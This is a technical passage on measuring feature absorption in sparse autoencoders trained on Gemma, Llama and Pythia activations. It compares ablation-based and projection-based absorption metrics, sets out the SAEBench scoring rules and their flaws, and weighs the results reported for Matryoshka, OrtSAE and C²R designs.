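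Even at earlier layers, the test probably misses many cases. It counts a word only if one latent has a clearly larger effect than the others, so it can miss absorption by two latents with similar effects. In the invented table above, latents with effects of 3.1 and 2.9 don't count, although the model depends heavily on both. A latent with an effect of 1.4 does count because the next largest effect is only 0.2. The problem might be worse in wide SAEs, which could represent "short" with several related latents, but Chanin and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

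The test also misses partial absorption, because the second step excludes any word on which a main latent fires even weakly. Chanin and colleagues accept both omissions and call the metric "a reasonable conservative baseline" that probably underestimates absorption.

The test could also overcount. In the "short" experiment, the team removed the probe component from latent 1085 to rule out the possibility that the model was relying on it only to identify the word. The general test doesn't include this step, so it could count a latent for another word as absorbing when its cosine is just above 0.025 and its ablation effect is large because the model needs it to recognise the word. This is somewhat less of a concern because the team found cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 for most absorbing latents, and the "short" latent falls in the same range. A stronger check would be to repeat the removal step on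 every token that the test counts, and keep only those on which the ablation effect disappears. This would add little computation because only tokens that pass the other conditions need it.

The test also has practical drawbacks. It needs a prompt that reliably gets the model to answer in one token, which is easy to write for first letters but much harder for many other concepts. It is also slow, even with integrated gradients and the cap of 200 tokens per letter, because researchers must run the model and compute gradients again for every SAE. Chanin and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because they wanted causal evidence that absorption exists. To score SAEs at any layer, *SAEBench* replaced the ablation step with a measurement of how much each latent contributes along the probe direction.

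## Testing for absorption by projection onto the probe direction

Before ablating anything, Chanin and colleagues compared how much latents 1085 and 6510 each contributed to the "starts with S" direction on the word "short". The projection test makes the same comparison across all active latents, without ablation.

It works because an SAE's output is a sum. The original activation vector equals the contributions of the active latents plus the decoder bias and the SAE error term, so its projection onto the probe direction splits up in the same way:

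a · p = Σ fᵢ(dᵢ · p) + b_dec · p + ε · p

Dividing one latent's term by *a* · *p* gives that latent's share of the activation's projection onto the first-letter direction. If the projection onto "starts with S" is 10 and the latent for "short" contributes 6, its share is 0.6. The length of *p* cancels out, so rescaling the probe doesn't change the share.

This calculation needs no answer from the model and no gradients. It also works past layer 17, as long as a probe can still read the letter from the activations at the word itself. *SAEBench* reports that its version takes about 26 minutes per SAE of width 16,000 on one consumer graphics card, after 33 minutes of setup that can be reused for later SAEs.

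### Three changes to the original test

Chanin and colleagues describe the projection test in an appendix, as three changes to their ablation metric. The basic change replaces the ablation effect with a minimum share. For latent *l* to count as absorbing, it must satisfy

f_l(d_l · p) / (a · p) > τ_c

where τ_c is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

They also allow several latents to absorb the feature together. In this version, the shares of the N latents that contribute most are added up before the comparison:

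Σ (top N latents) fₙ(dₙ · p) / (a · p) > τ_c

Suppose two latents for "short" each supply 0.35 of the projection. With τ_c at 0.5, neither passes alone, but with N = 2 their combined share of 0.7 does. The ablation metric would probably miss this case. The main metric omits this change because N would be another setting with no principled way to choose it.

The last change concerns the main latents, which had to be completely off in the ablation metric. Here they may fire weakly, provided that their total share stays at or below a second threshold:

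Σ (main latents) fₘ(dₘ · p) / (a · p) ≤ τ_m

Setting τ_m to 0 restores the original, strict form of the test. The appendix recommends no values for τ_c, N or τ_m, so two groups using the test could get different absorption rates from the same SAE.

### Why partial absorption needs a graded measure

*A is for Absorption* repeats the team's toy experiment with a parent feature of varying strength, and the results show what the strict form misses. The first three columns below give these results. The last two follow from them if the child latent's decoder direction has length 1 and the latent reconstructs the child feature at its full strength of 1. By Pythagoras, a child latent output of length 1.27 then has a component of √(1.27² − 1) ≈ 0.78 along the parent direction.

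| Input | Parent latent fires at | Child latent fires at | Parent direction from parent latent | Parent direction from child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone, strength 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both, parent strength 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Both, parent strength 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Both, parent strength 0.75 | 0 | 1.26 | 0 | 0.78 |

The contributions add up to the parent's true strength in the first three rows and slightly exceed it in the last. The child latent supplies most of the parent direction whenever both features are present, but the ablation metric could count only the last row as absorption, because the parent latent still fires in the two rows above it.

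The paper also repeats the experiment with the child occurring without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, and the child latent at 1.05. By the same arithmetic, the child latent contains about 0.32 of the parent direction. When the child occurred alone, its latent fired at 0.95, so it would have added about 0.29 of the absent parent feature. That error probably limits how much of the parent direction the child latent can absorb.

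A yes-or-no test needs a cutoff somewhere between these cases. With τ_m at 0.25, the parent latent firing at 0.22 would pass and the one firing at 0.67 would not, although both fire below full strength for the same reason. A fractional score avoids this problem by giving the two cases scores of about 0.78 and 0.32.

### How SAEBench scores a token

*SAEBench* adopted a fractional measure of absorption after manual inspection of real SAEs revealed main latents that fired weakly and groups of latents that shared the absorption. In some SAEs, most cases involved one or both patterns.

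The preparation is the same as for the ablation metric, except that the search for main latents stops at k = 10 instead of 15. Every held-out token whose first letter the probe classifies correctly then gets a score. Let *M* be the total contribution of the main latents along the probe direction, and *A* the total contribution of the absorbing latents. The token's score is

A / (A + M)

provided that two conditions hold:

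M < a · p

A / (a · p) ≥ τ_pa

A token can score above 0 only if the main latents don't account for the whole projection onto the probe direction and other latents make up at least a minimum share of it. Otherwise, the token scores 0 but still counts in the average.

A latent can count as absorbing if it isn't a main latent, its contribution is positive, and its cosine similarity with the probe is at least τ_ps. If more than A_max latents qualify, only the A_max with the largest contributions count. With the published settings, most of these limits have no effect.

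| Setting | Purpose | Published value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ_fs | Rise in F1 needed to add a main latent | 0.03 | Same as in the ablation metric |
| τ_ps | Minimum cosine for an absorbing latent | −1 | Excludes nothing |
| A_max | Maximum number of absorbing latents | Size of the dictionary | No limit |
| τ_pa | Minimum share from absorbing latents | 0 | Excludes nothing when a · p is positive |

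With these values, every active latent outside the main set counts as absorbing if it contributes anything along the probe direction, whereas the ablation metric required a cosine above 0.025. *SAEBench* describes its score as the proportion of the SAE's representation that absorbing latents account for, but these settings barely distinguish absorbing latents from other active latents outside the main set.

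The condition on *M* also makes the score discontinuous. For example, when an activation's projection is 10 and other latents contribute 3, the score is 3/12.9, or 0.23, if the main latents contribute 9.9, but 0 if they contribute 10.1.

### One token under all three rules

An invented token, "short" again, shows how far the rules can diverge. Its activation has a projection of 10 onto the "starts with S" direction, made up as follows:

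- main latent: 1
- latent for "short": 6
- all other latents together: 1
- SAE error term: 2

The decoder bias contributes nothing here, and each of the other latents contributes a small positive amount.

Under the ablation rule, this token doesn't count as absorbed. The main latent fires, so the token is not a false negative, and nobody measures the effect of switching off the latent for "short".

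Under the appendix rule, the latent for "short" has a share of 6/10 = 0.6 and the main latent has a share of 1/10 = 0.1. The token counts as absorbed if τ_c is below 0.6 and τ_m is at least 0.1. If τ_m is 0, the token doesn't count.

Under *SAEBench*'s rule, *M* is 1, which is below 10, and *A* is 6 + 1 = 7. The score is 7/(7 + 1) = 0.875.

Two variations show what changes each rule's result. The last column uses the appendix rule with N = 1, τ_c = 0.5 and τ_m = 0.2, values chosen only for this example.

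| Token | Ablation rule | SAEBench | Appendix rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Not absorbed | 0.875 | Absorbed |
| Main latent off, error term 3 | Depends on the ablation effects | 1 | Absorbed |
| Three latents contribute 2 each in place of the 6 | Not absorbed | 0.875 | Not absorbed |

Splitting the 6 among three latents doesn't change *SAEBench*'s score, because the score adds up all the contributions. The appendix rule would need N = 3 to count that token.

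*SAEBench*'s 0.875 is also higher than 7/10, the share of the activation that the other latents supply, because *SAEBench* divides by the latents' total contribution (8). The appendix rule divides by the whole projection (10), which includes the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### From tokens to a score for the whole SAE

*SAEBench* outputs three main numbers for each letter. The mean absorption fraction is the average token score. The full absorption rate is the number of fully absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. The number of split features is the number of main latents, so a value of 1 means the letter has not split. *Feature Hedging* (2025), which uses the benchmark's default settings, uses the absorption fraction to measure partial absorption and also reports how well the best single latent classifies each letter.

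A results file on Hugging Face gives these numbers for a layer 0 SAE with a width of 32,768, trained on Gemma-2-2B.

| Letter | Tokens the probe identified | Mean absorption fraction | Full absorption rate | Main latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1,075 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 1 |
| E | 1,581 | 0.765 | 0.492 | 1 |
| L | 1,188 | 0.490 | 0.171 | 2 |
| P | 2,346 | 0.214 | 0.246 | 1 |
| X | 102 | 0.142 | 0 | 1 |
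| C | 2,836 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Mean of all 26 letters | | 0.226 | 0.133 | 1.19 |

The full absorption rate uses every eligible token, without a cap of 200. For S, the file lists 985 fully absorbed tokens out of 2,892.

The bottom row is a plain average over letters, whereas *SAEBench*'s text describes an average over all correctly classified tokens. Weighting by tokens would raise the mean fraction in this file from 0.226 to 0.234 and the full rate from 0.133 to 0.156. A few extreme letters affect the mean fraction more than the choice of average does. O and E together account for 27% of the total fraction, and without them the mean is 0.178.

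A very high fraction can also mean that the SAE has no proper latent for the letter. The test always selects a main latent, even if the best one available is poor, and when it is poor, other latents contribute most of the letter direction. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same letter task but accepts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. Knowing whether O's main latent meets that standard would help interpret its fraction of 0.842.

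The full absorption rate is harder to interpret than the fraction because *SAEBench*'s appendix gives no formula for it and the settings recorded in the file include no threshold. Some fully absorbed tokens have a fraction below 1, although the fraction should be 1 when the main latents are off, since *M* is then 0. For P, the 2,346 token scores add up to about 502, but 576 tokens count as fully absorbed, so at least 75 of those must have scored below 1. Either a token can count as fully absorbed while a main latent fires weakly, or some of these tokens failed one of the conditions for the fraction. The full rate and the fraction are therefore separate measurements, and subtracting one from the other does not give the amount of partial absorption.

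The mean fraction and the full rate can be far apart or close together. In the layer 12 file on Hugging Face, they are 0.052 and 0.037. If a paper reports "the absorption score" without naming the output, readers can't tell which one it means. *SAEBench* makes this more confusing by plotting 1 minus the score so that higher is better, which would turn a fraction of 0.226 into 0.774.

Reproducing a published score also requires the right version of the code. The layer 0 file lists the benchmark's version as "Unknown". The SAEBench software package's page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, points to a branch called stable_paper_version, which pins the versions of all dependencies and reproduces the paper's results.

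### Negative contributions

A latent's contribution along the probe direction can be positive or negative. *SAEBench* leaves negative contributions out of *A*, which makes sense for a single latent, because a latent that reduces "starts with S" can't be supplying it. But with many latents, leaving out the negative contributions can produce a positive score even when the contributions cancel. Suppose the activation's projection is 10, the main latent contributes 8, and the error term contributes the other 2. Forty more latents are active, of which 20 contribute 0.1 each and 20 contribute −0.1 each. These 40 contributions sum to zero, but *A* includes only the positive ones, so *A* is 2 and the score is 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2.

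These small terms can't be the main influence on *SAEBench*'s results, because SAEs with a higher L0 have more of them, and *SAEBench* found less absorption at higher L0. They could still affect comparisons between SAEs with similar scores. A simple check is to also compute the net contribution of all the non-main latents. In the example it is 0, which shows that the other latents have not taken over from the main one. The appendix rule with a small N avoids most of the problem because it counts only the largest contributions.

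Main latents can cause a different error because researchers select them by how well their activations classify the letter, which doesn't guarantee that their decoder directions point along the probe. If *A* is 6 and *M* is −1, the formula gives 6/5, or 1.2, but a proportion can't exceed 1.

### Small denominators

Dividing by a · p assumes that it is comfortably above zero, but the probe's correct answer doesn't guarantee that. The probe classifies a word as starting with S when w · a + b is positive, and dividing by the length of *w* gives

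a · p > −b / |w|

If the offset *b* is negative, every correctly classified token has a projection above a positive minimum, but if *b* is positive, the projection can be close to zero or negative. Under the appendix rule, a latent that contributes 0.3 to a projection of 0.5 has a share of 0.6, the same as one that contributes 6 to a projection of 10. If the projection is negative, every positive contribution has a negative share, and *SAEBench* gives the token a score of 0.

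*SAEBench*'s denominator, A + M, can be small even when a · p is large. Suppose the main latent is off, the other latents contribute 0.1 in total, and the error term contributes the remaining 9.9 of the projection. The score is then 0.1/0.1 = 1, the maximum, although the other latents have absorbed very little. The τ_pa condition could prevent this, but the published threshold is 0. Setting it to 0.1 would exclude this token because the other latents supply only 1% of the projection.

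### The error term

In that last example, the SAE has mostly failed to reconstruct the letter, but the score makes it look absorbed. The score can't distinguish absorption from failed reconstruction because it compares latents only with each other. If the main latent contributes 4 and an absorbing latent contributes 1, the score is 0.2 whether the activation's projection is 5 or 10. When the projection is 10, half of the first-letter information is missing from the SAE's latents.

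Poor reconstruction also makes a token more likely to satisfy M < a · p. An L1 penalty pushes latent activations down, so a main latent might contribute only 9 when a · p is 10, even if nothing is absorbing its feature. Any small positive contribution from another latent then produces a score above 0.

The error may not be random, so it may not average out over many tokens. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* found that a linear transformation of the input activation explains a large part of SAE error vectors, so some of the error could consistently lie along the probe direction. This is easy to check for first letters by computing (ε · p)/(a · p) for each token and reporting the average next to the absorption score. If the average is large, the fraction describes only a small part of the letter direction.

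The same check applies to the decoder bias. The bias adds the same amount on every token, so it can't encode which letter a word starts with, but it still counts towards a · p. If a · p is 10 and the bias contributes 4, even a perfect main latent has only 6 left to contribute.

### Where a direction is written and what the model uses

Even if none of these problems arises, the projection shows only which latents write the probe direction. That direction separates S-words from other words, but the model may use a somewhat different one when it spells. Chanin and colleagues checked that the model used the probe direction for "short", but the projection test scores every token without this check. For the feature "is capitalised", Dvořák found some absorption with the projection test and none with the ablation test.

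How much this matters depends on what the SAE is for. Someone using the "starts with S" latent as a detector needs to know when it doesn't fire, or fires too weakly, on S-words. These failures matter whether or not the model then spells the word, and the ablation test could miss them if the model isn't using the first-letter information. For changing the model's behaviour by editing latents, the user needs to know which latents the model depends on, and a large projection only suggests that it depends on a given latent.

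In the early and middle layers, researchers can combine the two tests. They can score every token by projection, sample the high-scoring ones, and ablate the latent that contributes most to each score. If the model's answer rarely changes, the high scores are poor evidence that those latents have taken over the parent's role in the model's computation. This check no longer works with the spelling prompt in the last layers of Gemma-2-2B, so projection scores there measure only how the SAE has divided up the direction.

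## Comparing autoencoders by their absorption scores

A single absorption score is hard to interpret because small contributions from unrelated latents can raise it above zero even in a good SAE. Absorption scores are more useful for comparing SAEs trained in the same way. *SAEBench* (ICML 2025) provides a large set of SAEs for such comparisons.

The team trained over 200 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The SAEs have widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Every SAE processed the same 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text, in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain why one SAE scores better than another on the same model.

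The set covers seven architectures, which differ mainly in how they keep most latents inactive. It includes ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU SAEs and TopK SAEs. It also includes P-annealing SAEs, which change the form of the penalty during training, and Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. BatchTopK SAEs fix the number of active latents per batch rather than per token, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Matryoshka SAEs add a nested training objective to BatchTopK.

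*SAEBench* groups its eight metrics under four headings. The reconstruction metric measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the model's activations. For interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict where the latent will fire. Concept detection includes absorption and sparse probing. Sparse probing tests how well one or a few latents classify labelled concepts such as professions. The four disentanglement metrics test whether researchers can edit one concept through its latents without disturbing others.

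The team calls absorption and sparse probing diagnostic metrics. Most of the others correspond to a practical task, such as removing a gender bias from a classifier. A low absorption score shows only that an SAE mostly avoids one known fault on one task, not that the SAE is good overall. The team advises against combining the metrics into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, leaves out absorption because that metric diagnoses a specific failure, so the audit's results neither support nor undermine the absorption score.

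### What SAEBench found

Absorption fell as L0 rose, which agrees with the proof by Chanin and colleagues that sparsity favors absorption. It increased as width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs, whose widths range from 16,000 to about a million, also had more absorption at larger widths, in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

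Undertraining might explain part of the width effect, because the *SAEBench* team trained wide SAEs on no more tokens than narrow ones. The team's checkpoints offer some evidence against this. On many metrics, SAEs of width 16,000 reached most of their final performance within the first 50 million tokens. But the team checked this only for TopK and ReLU SAEs at that width, and wider SAEs may need more tokens.

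ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption scores and the worst reconstruction, but the two rankings differed considerably for the other architectures. At an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst reconstruction was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on reconstruction but had the least absorption. P-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs, although they reconstructed activations less well.

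In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch at layer 20 of both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared their own design, also called OrtSAE, with three others at a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 70.

| SAE | Gemma: variance explained | Gemma: absorption | Llama: variance explained | Llama: absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.704 | 0.490 |
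| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.769 | 0.148 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.722 | 0.022 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.762 | 0.070 |

BatchTopK had the best reconstruction in both models but the second-worst absorption. Absorption scores are hard to compare across models because neither model consistently had more absorption. In the table, ReLU SAEs had more absorption in Llama than in Gemma, while BatchTopK SAEs had less.

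*SAEBench* found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma, both for absorption and for the other metrics that rely on labelled concepts. It suggests that smaller models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. This is plausible, since the absorption score depends on good probes. But Pythia also differs from Gemma in its tokenizer and training data, so size may not be the only cause. Comparing the F1 scores of the letter probes in the two models would be a simple first check.

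### How Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption

A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested SAEs that share latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put 65,536 latents in a fixed order and formed five SAEs from the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all of them. Each had to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, and training minimised the sum of the five errors. The smallest SAE has few latents to spare for single words, so "starts with S" should get a latent there and "short" a later one. If the S latent then stopped firing on "short", the smallest SAE would lose the first-letter information, because it can't use the latent for "short". For an input f₁ + f₂, where f₁ is the parent feature and f₂ the child, the smallest SAE's squared error is 1 if the parent latent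 fires fully, since only f₂ is missing, and 2 if the parent latent is off. An ordinary SAE can turn the parent latent off without increasing its error, because the child latent is always available to supply f₁.

This protection depends on the order of the latents. If the parent and child latents enter at the same stage, every dictionary that contains one also contains the other, so nesting adds no penalty for absorption. If the child latent comes first, nesting can encourage absorption, because the smaller dictionary has only that latent to reconstruct both features.

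Nesting greatly reduced absorption. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for their Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needed an average of one main latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

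Their variants suggest that researchers can choose how much reconstruction to give up for lower absorption. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five improved reconstruction but worsened absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made both reconstruction and interpretability significantly worse. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in training let the language model predict text about as well as with a BatchTopK SAE, but it increased absorption.

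### When a lower score is only a higher L0

Because absorption falls as L0 rises, an SAE can seem to improve on another just by using more latents per token. Results from three papers, all for BatchTopK SAEs with a width of 65,536 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, show how large this effect can be. Korznikov and colleagues report that OrtSAE lowered absorption by 0.17, or 65%, which implies a baseline of about 0.26 at an L0 of 70. The value at an L0 of 100 comes from *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

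| L0 | Absorption in BatchTopK | Training text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.49 | The Pile | Bussmann and colleagues |
| 70 | about 0.26 | OpenWebText | Korznikov and colleagues |
| 100 | 0.19 | OpenWebText | Jin and colleagues |

The last SAE has 61% less absorption than the first, although both are BatchTopK SAEs. Someone who presented the last one as a new design could claim this reduction as an improvement. The two SAEs also differ in training text and learning rate, so L0 may not account for the whole gap. The SAEs with L0 of 70 and 100 are a closer match because they share training text, learning rate and batch size.

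Smaller mismatches matter too. Suppose a new SAE has an L0 of 87 and an absorption score of 0.22. Compared with the BatchTopK score of 0.26 at an L0 of 70, that is a 15% improvement. But a straight line between the BatchTopK scores at 70 and 100 gives an expected score at 87 of

0.26 − (17/30) × (0.26 − 0.19) = 0.22

The new SAE is therefore no better than BatchTopK at the same L0. Mismatches in L0 are common because researchers can set it directly only in TopK-style SAEs. With a sparsity penalty, they have to adjust the penalty's strength and may miss the L0 they want.

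*SAEBench* recommends training several SAEs of a new design with L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside baselines trained in the same way. If the new design has less absorption across the whole range, a difference in L0 can't explain the result. If the curves of absorption against L0 cross, the claim should be limited to the range where the new design is better. It also helps to report how many latents are active on the tokens used in the absorption test. *SAEBench* calculates L0 on ordinary web text, and two SAEs with the same L0 there could use different numbers of latents in a spelling prompt.

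The SAEs being compared should also have the same width. Bussmann and colleagues used all the latents of their Matryoshka SAEs in the main comparison. Scoring only the first 2,048 would have compared a narrow SAE with a wide one and probably made the nested design look better than it is. Training should use the same number of tokens, from the same text in the same order.

### What later designs report

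OrtSAE reduces absorption by penalising latents whose decoder directions are too similar. In the two-feature example, full absorption gives the child latent the decoder direction f₁ + f₂, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's direction f₁, compared with 0 in the clean solution. Absorption therefore increases OrtSAE's training loss through a penalty that an ordinary SAE doesn't have. The two-feature example probably overstates this increase, because the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found in real SAEs were much less similar to the probe direction, and the penalty is the square of the similarity.

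Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless report the 65% reduction at layer 12, and at layer 20 OrtSAE had less than half as much absorption as BatchTopK in both models. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, with variance explained falling from 0.843 to 0.836 in Gemma and from 0.769 to 0.762 in Llama. The method also adds little computation, because it compares latents in random groups and can apply the penalty on only every fifth training step.

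Jin and colleagues argue that OrtSAE addresses absorption only indirectly, since it changes decoder directions while absorption concerns when latents fire. Their own method, C²R, is a training penalty on pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. It depends on how strongly both latents fire across a whole batch:

ρ² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, with negative values set to 0, and Zᵢ is the vector of latent i's activations on every token in the batch. ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of those activations.

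An example with four inputs shows why this could help. Suppose the parent feature is present in all four inputs and the child feature is present only in the last.

| | Parent latent | Child latent | Sum of activations | Sum of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Absorbed | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.41 | 4.41 | 3.15 |

An L1 penalty favours absorption because it uses the sum of activations. The sum of lengths favours the clean solution, and ρ² strengthens this effect because the decoder directions are similar only under absorption. The clean solution's advantage in length depends on how often the parent occurs alone. With one parent-only input and one joint input, the two solutions would have equal sums of lengths. Jin and colleagues derive a condition of this kind for their theoretical guarantee, and it held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they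 checked.

They also trained each design five times with different random seeds, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 100. Their KL score measures how closely the language model's predictions match its original predictions when it uses the SAE's reconstruction, and 1 is a perfect match.

| SAE | Absorption | KL score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 ± 0.0008 |
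| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 ± 0.0006 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 ± 0.0004 |

Jin and colleagues describe C²R as best on absorption in this experiment, but Matryoshka's score is clearly lower. Elsewhere, they restrict the claim to methods that preserve reconstruction, which fits the table better. But Matryoshka's KL score is only 0.0024 below BatchTopK's, and many users might accept that loss for an 81% reduction in absorption.

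C²R's lead over OrtSAE is much less certain than its lead over plain BatchTopK. The averages for C²R and OrtSAE differ by 0.016, which is less than the spread of either design, while C²R's improvement over BatchTopK is about five times the larger spread. Korznikov and colleagues' figures for OrtSAE also vary. At an L0 of 70, the absorption rate works out to about 0.09 in their main comparison, but it is about 0.15 to 0.20 in an appendix that varies the number of random groups.

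Papers disagree about how noisy such benchmarks are. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to distinguish improvements in architecture, and propose using synthetic data with known features instead. *SAEBench* acknowledges noise in some of its metrics but reports clear differences between architectures on absorption. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that five runs are enough for the absorption score to separate Matryoshka from BatchTopK, but too few to separate C²R from OrtSAE.

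Repeated runs matter for Matryoshka SAEs too, because nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* reports the standard deviation across letters, which shows how uneven one SAE's results are. Researchers also need the variation between runs to judge whether one training method is better than another.

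### Reading absorption beside other scores

C²R also shows that a training method can easily lower absorption at the expense of reconstruction. Jin and colleagues tried five penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10. Absorption fell with each increase, while reconstruction stayed stable up to 5 and began to degrade at 10. When they removed the factor based on cosine similarity, or applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only the nearest, absorption fell sharply but reconstruction became significantly worse. These SAEs would look like the best ones if only absorption scores were reported.

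The team chose a strength of 5 because it gave the largest reduction in absorption without harming reconstruction. This is reasonable, but it means the team used the letter task both to help set the penalty and to evaluate it. A stricter approach would be to tune on half the letters and report the result on the other half.

Sparse probing checks for a different problem, a main latent that avoids absorption by firing on too many words. The most relevant measure is how well the best single latent classifies each letter. *Feature Hedging* notes that the benchmark calculates this as part of the absorption test. *SAEBench*'s general sparse-probing score is less helpful because it covers other concepts, such as professions and sentiment, and its values fall within a narrow range. ReLU SAEs of width 65,000 with an L0 above 200 scored best when the probe could use only one latent, even though ReLU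 SAEs did worst on absorption.

Other architecture papers use the letter score as one piece of evidence among several. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption than selected baselines on Gemma-2-2B at L0 values of 8, 16, 32 and 64. In its design, a latent can fire only when two simpler units are both active, which the paper suggests may limit full absorption. The tested L0 values are all well below 200 and cover only the lower part of the range that *SAEBench* recommends. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes SAEs whose latents can have negative activations, uses the benchmark's default settings, so its scores are easier to compare with those in other papers.

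### Whether the gains extend beyond letters

Bussmann and colleagues examined a second hierarchy only through examples. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent that fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents still had a general latent that fired on such names. This suggests that nesting can help with more than spelling, but a few examples are not enough to establish how often it does.

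Korznikov and colleagues mention testing "hierarchical concept domains" as well as first letters, but they report a single absorption rate for each SAE, so we can't tell whether OrtSAE helped equally with both. Jin and colleagues measured absorption only on first letters, as did *Tree SAE*, which builds a hierarchy into the SAE's design.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* is an exception because it reports separate scores for letters and concept families across a range of matched sparsity levels on GPT-2.

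## Measuring absorption in other known hierarchies

Very few people have measured absorption on anything except spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), measures it on ten families of concepts, and Dvořák's blog post measures it on capitalisation. *SAEBench* uses pigs and mammals as an example to explain absorption but scores SAEs on first letters. Papers on newer designs, such as *AdaptiveK* (2025), also score them on first letters. Convenience probably explains much of this, since most other hierarchies lack at least one of the properties that make letters easy to test.

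### What the test needs from a hierarchy

In a hierarchy used to measure absorption, the child feature must imply the parent feature. Exceptions to this rule weakened absorption in the toy experiments, so the same SAE can score differently on a strict hierarchy and a loose one. Parts of speech are therefore a poor choice for many English words, such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb.

The labels must also be nearly complete. If a list of mammals omits "okapi", a mammal latent that fires on "okapi" appears to have a false positive, and enough omissions could prevent it from being identified as the main latent.

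A probe should be tested on members of the parent category that were held out of training, because it may have learned only the individual members. Suppose a model had a separate direction for each of the seven weekdays and none for "weekday" in general. A probe trained on all seven could add up their directions, and it would pass a test on new sentences containing the same seven words. On "Tuesday", the whole projection onto the probe direction would come from the Tuesday latent, so that latent would appear to have absorbed a parent feature even though none existed.

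Each class needs enough examples and enough different members. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested how well single SAE latents recover known categories, including the biological classification of 123,495 species. They kept only categories with at least 100 species, which left 276 families but only 43 genera. The genus is the level directly above species, so they could test few of the closest parent categories.

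Unlike the projection metric, the ablation metric also needs a prompt with a one-token answer that the model usually gets right.

| Hierarchy | Does the child imply the parent? | Labels | Examples | One-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | Always | From spelling | Plentiful for most letters | Yes |
| Last letter | Always | From spelling | Plentiful for common endings | Yes |
| Capitalisation | Always | From spelling | Plentiful | Yes, but only two answers |
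| Word families with a shared suffix | Always, if the parent is the spelling | From spelling | Often few | Usually |
| Weekdays, colours and similar families | Depends on the sense | Short word lists | Few members, many occurrences | Usually |
| City to country | Depends on which city | Place-name databases | Many for large countries | If the country's name is one token |
| Animal to mammal | Yes, once the sense is clear | Biological databases | Few common names | Yes |

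Last letters look as good as first letters in the table, but the model may identify them less accurately. Hiraoka and Inui found that spelling accuracy falls at later positions in a token, so both the probe and the model's answers need checking again. Capitalisation follows from the token itself, because "Dog" and "dog" are different tokens, but with only two possible answers, random guessing is right half the time. For suffixes, "ends in -ing" is a reliable parent but "is a present participle" is not, because words such as "king" end in -ing without being participles.

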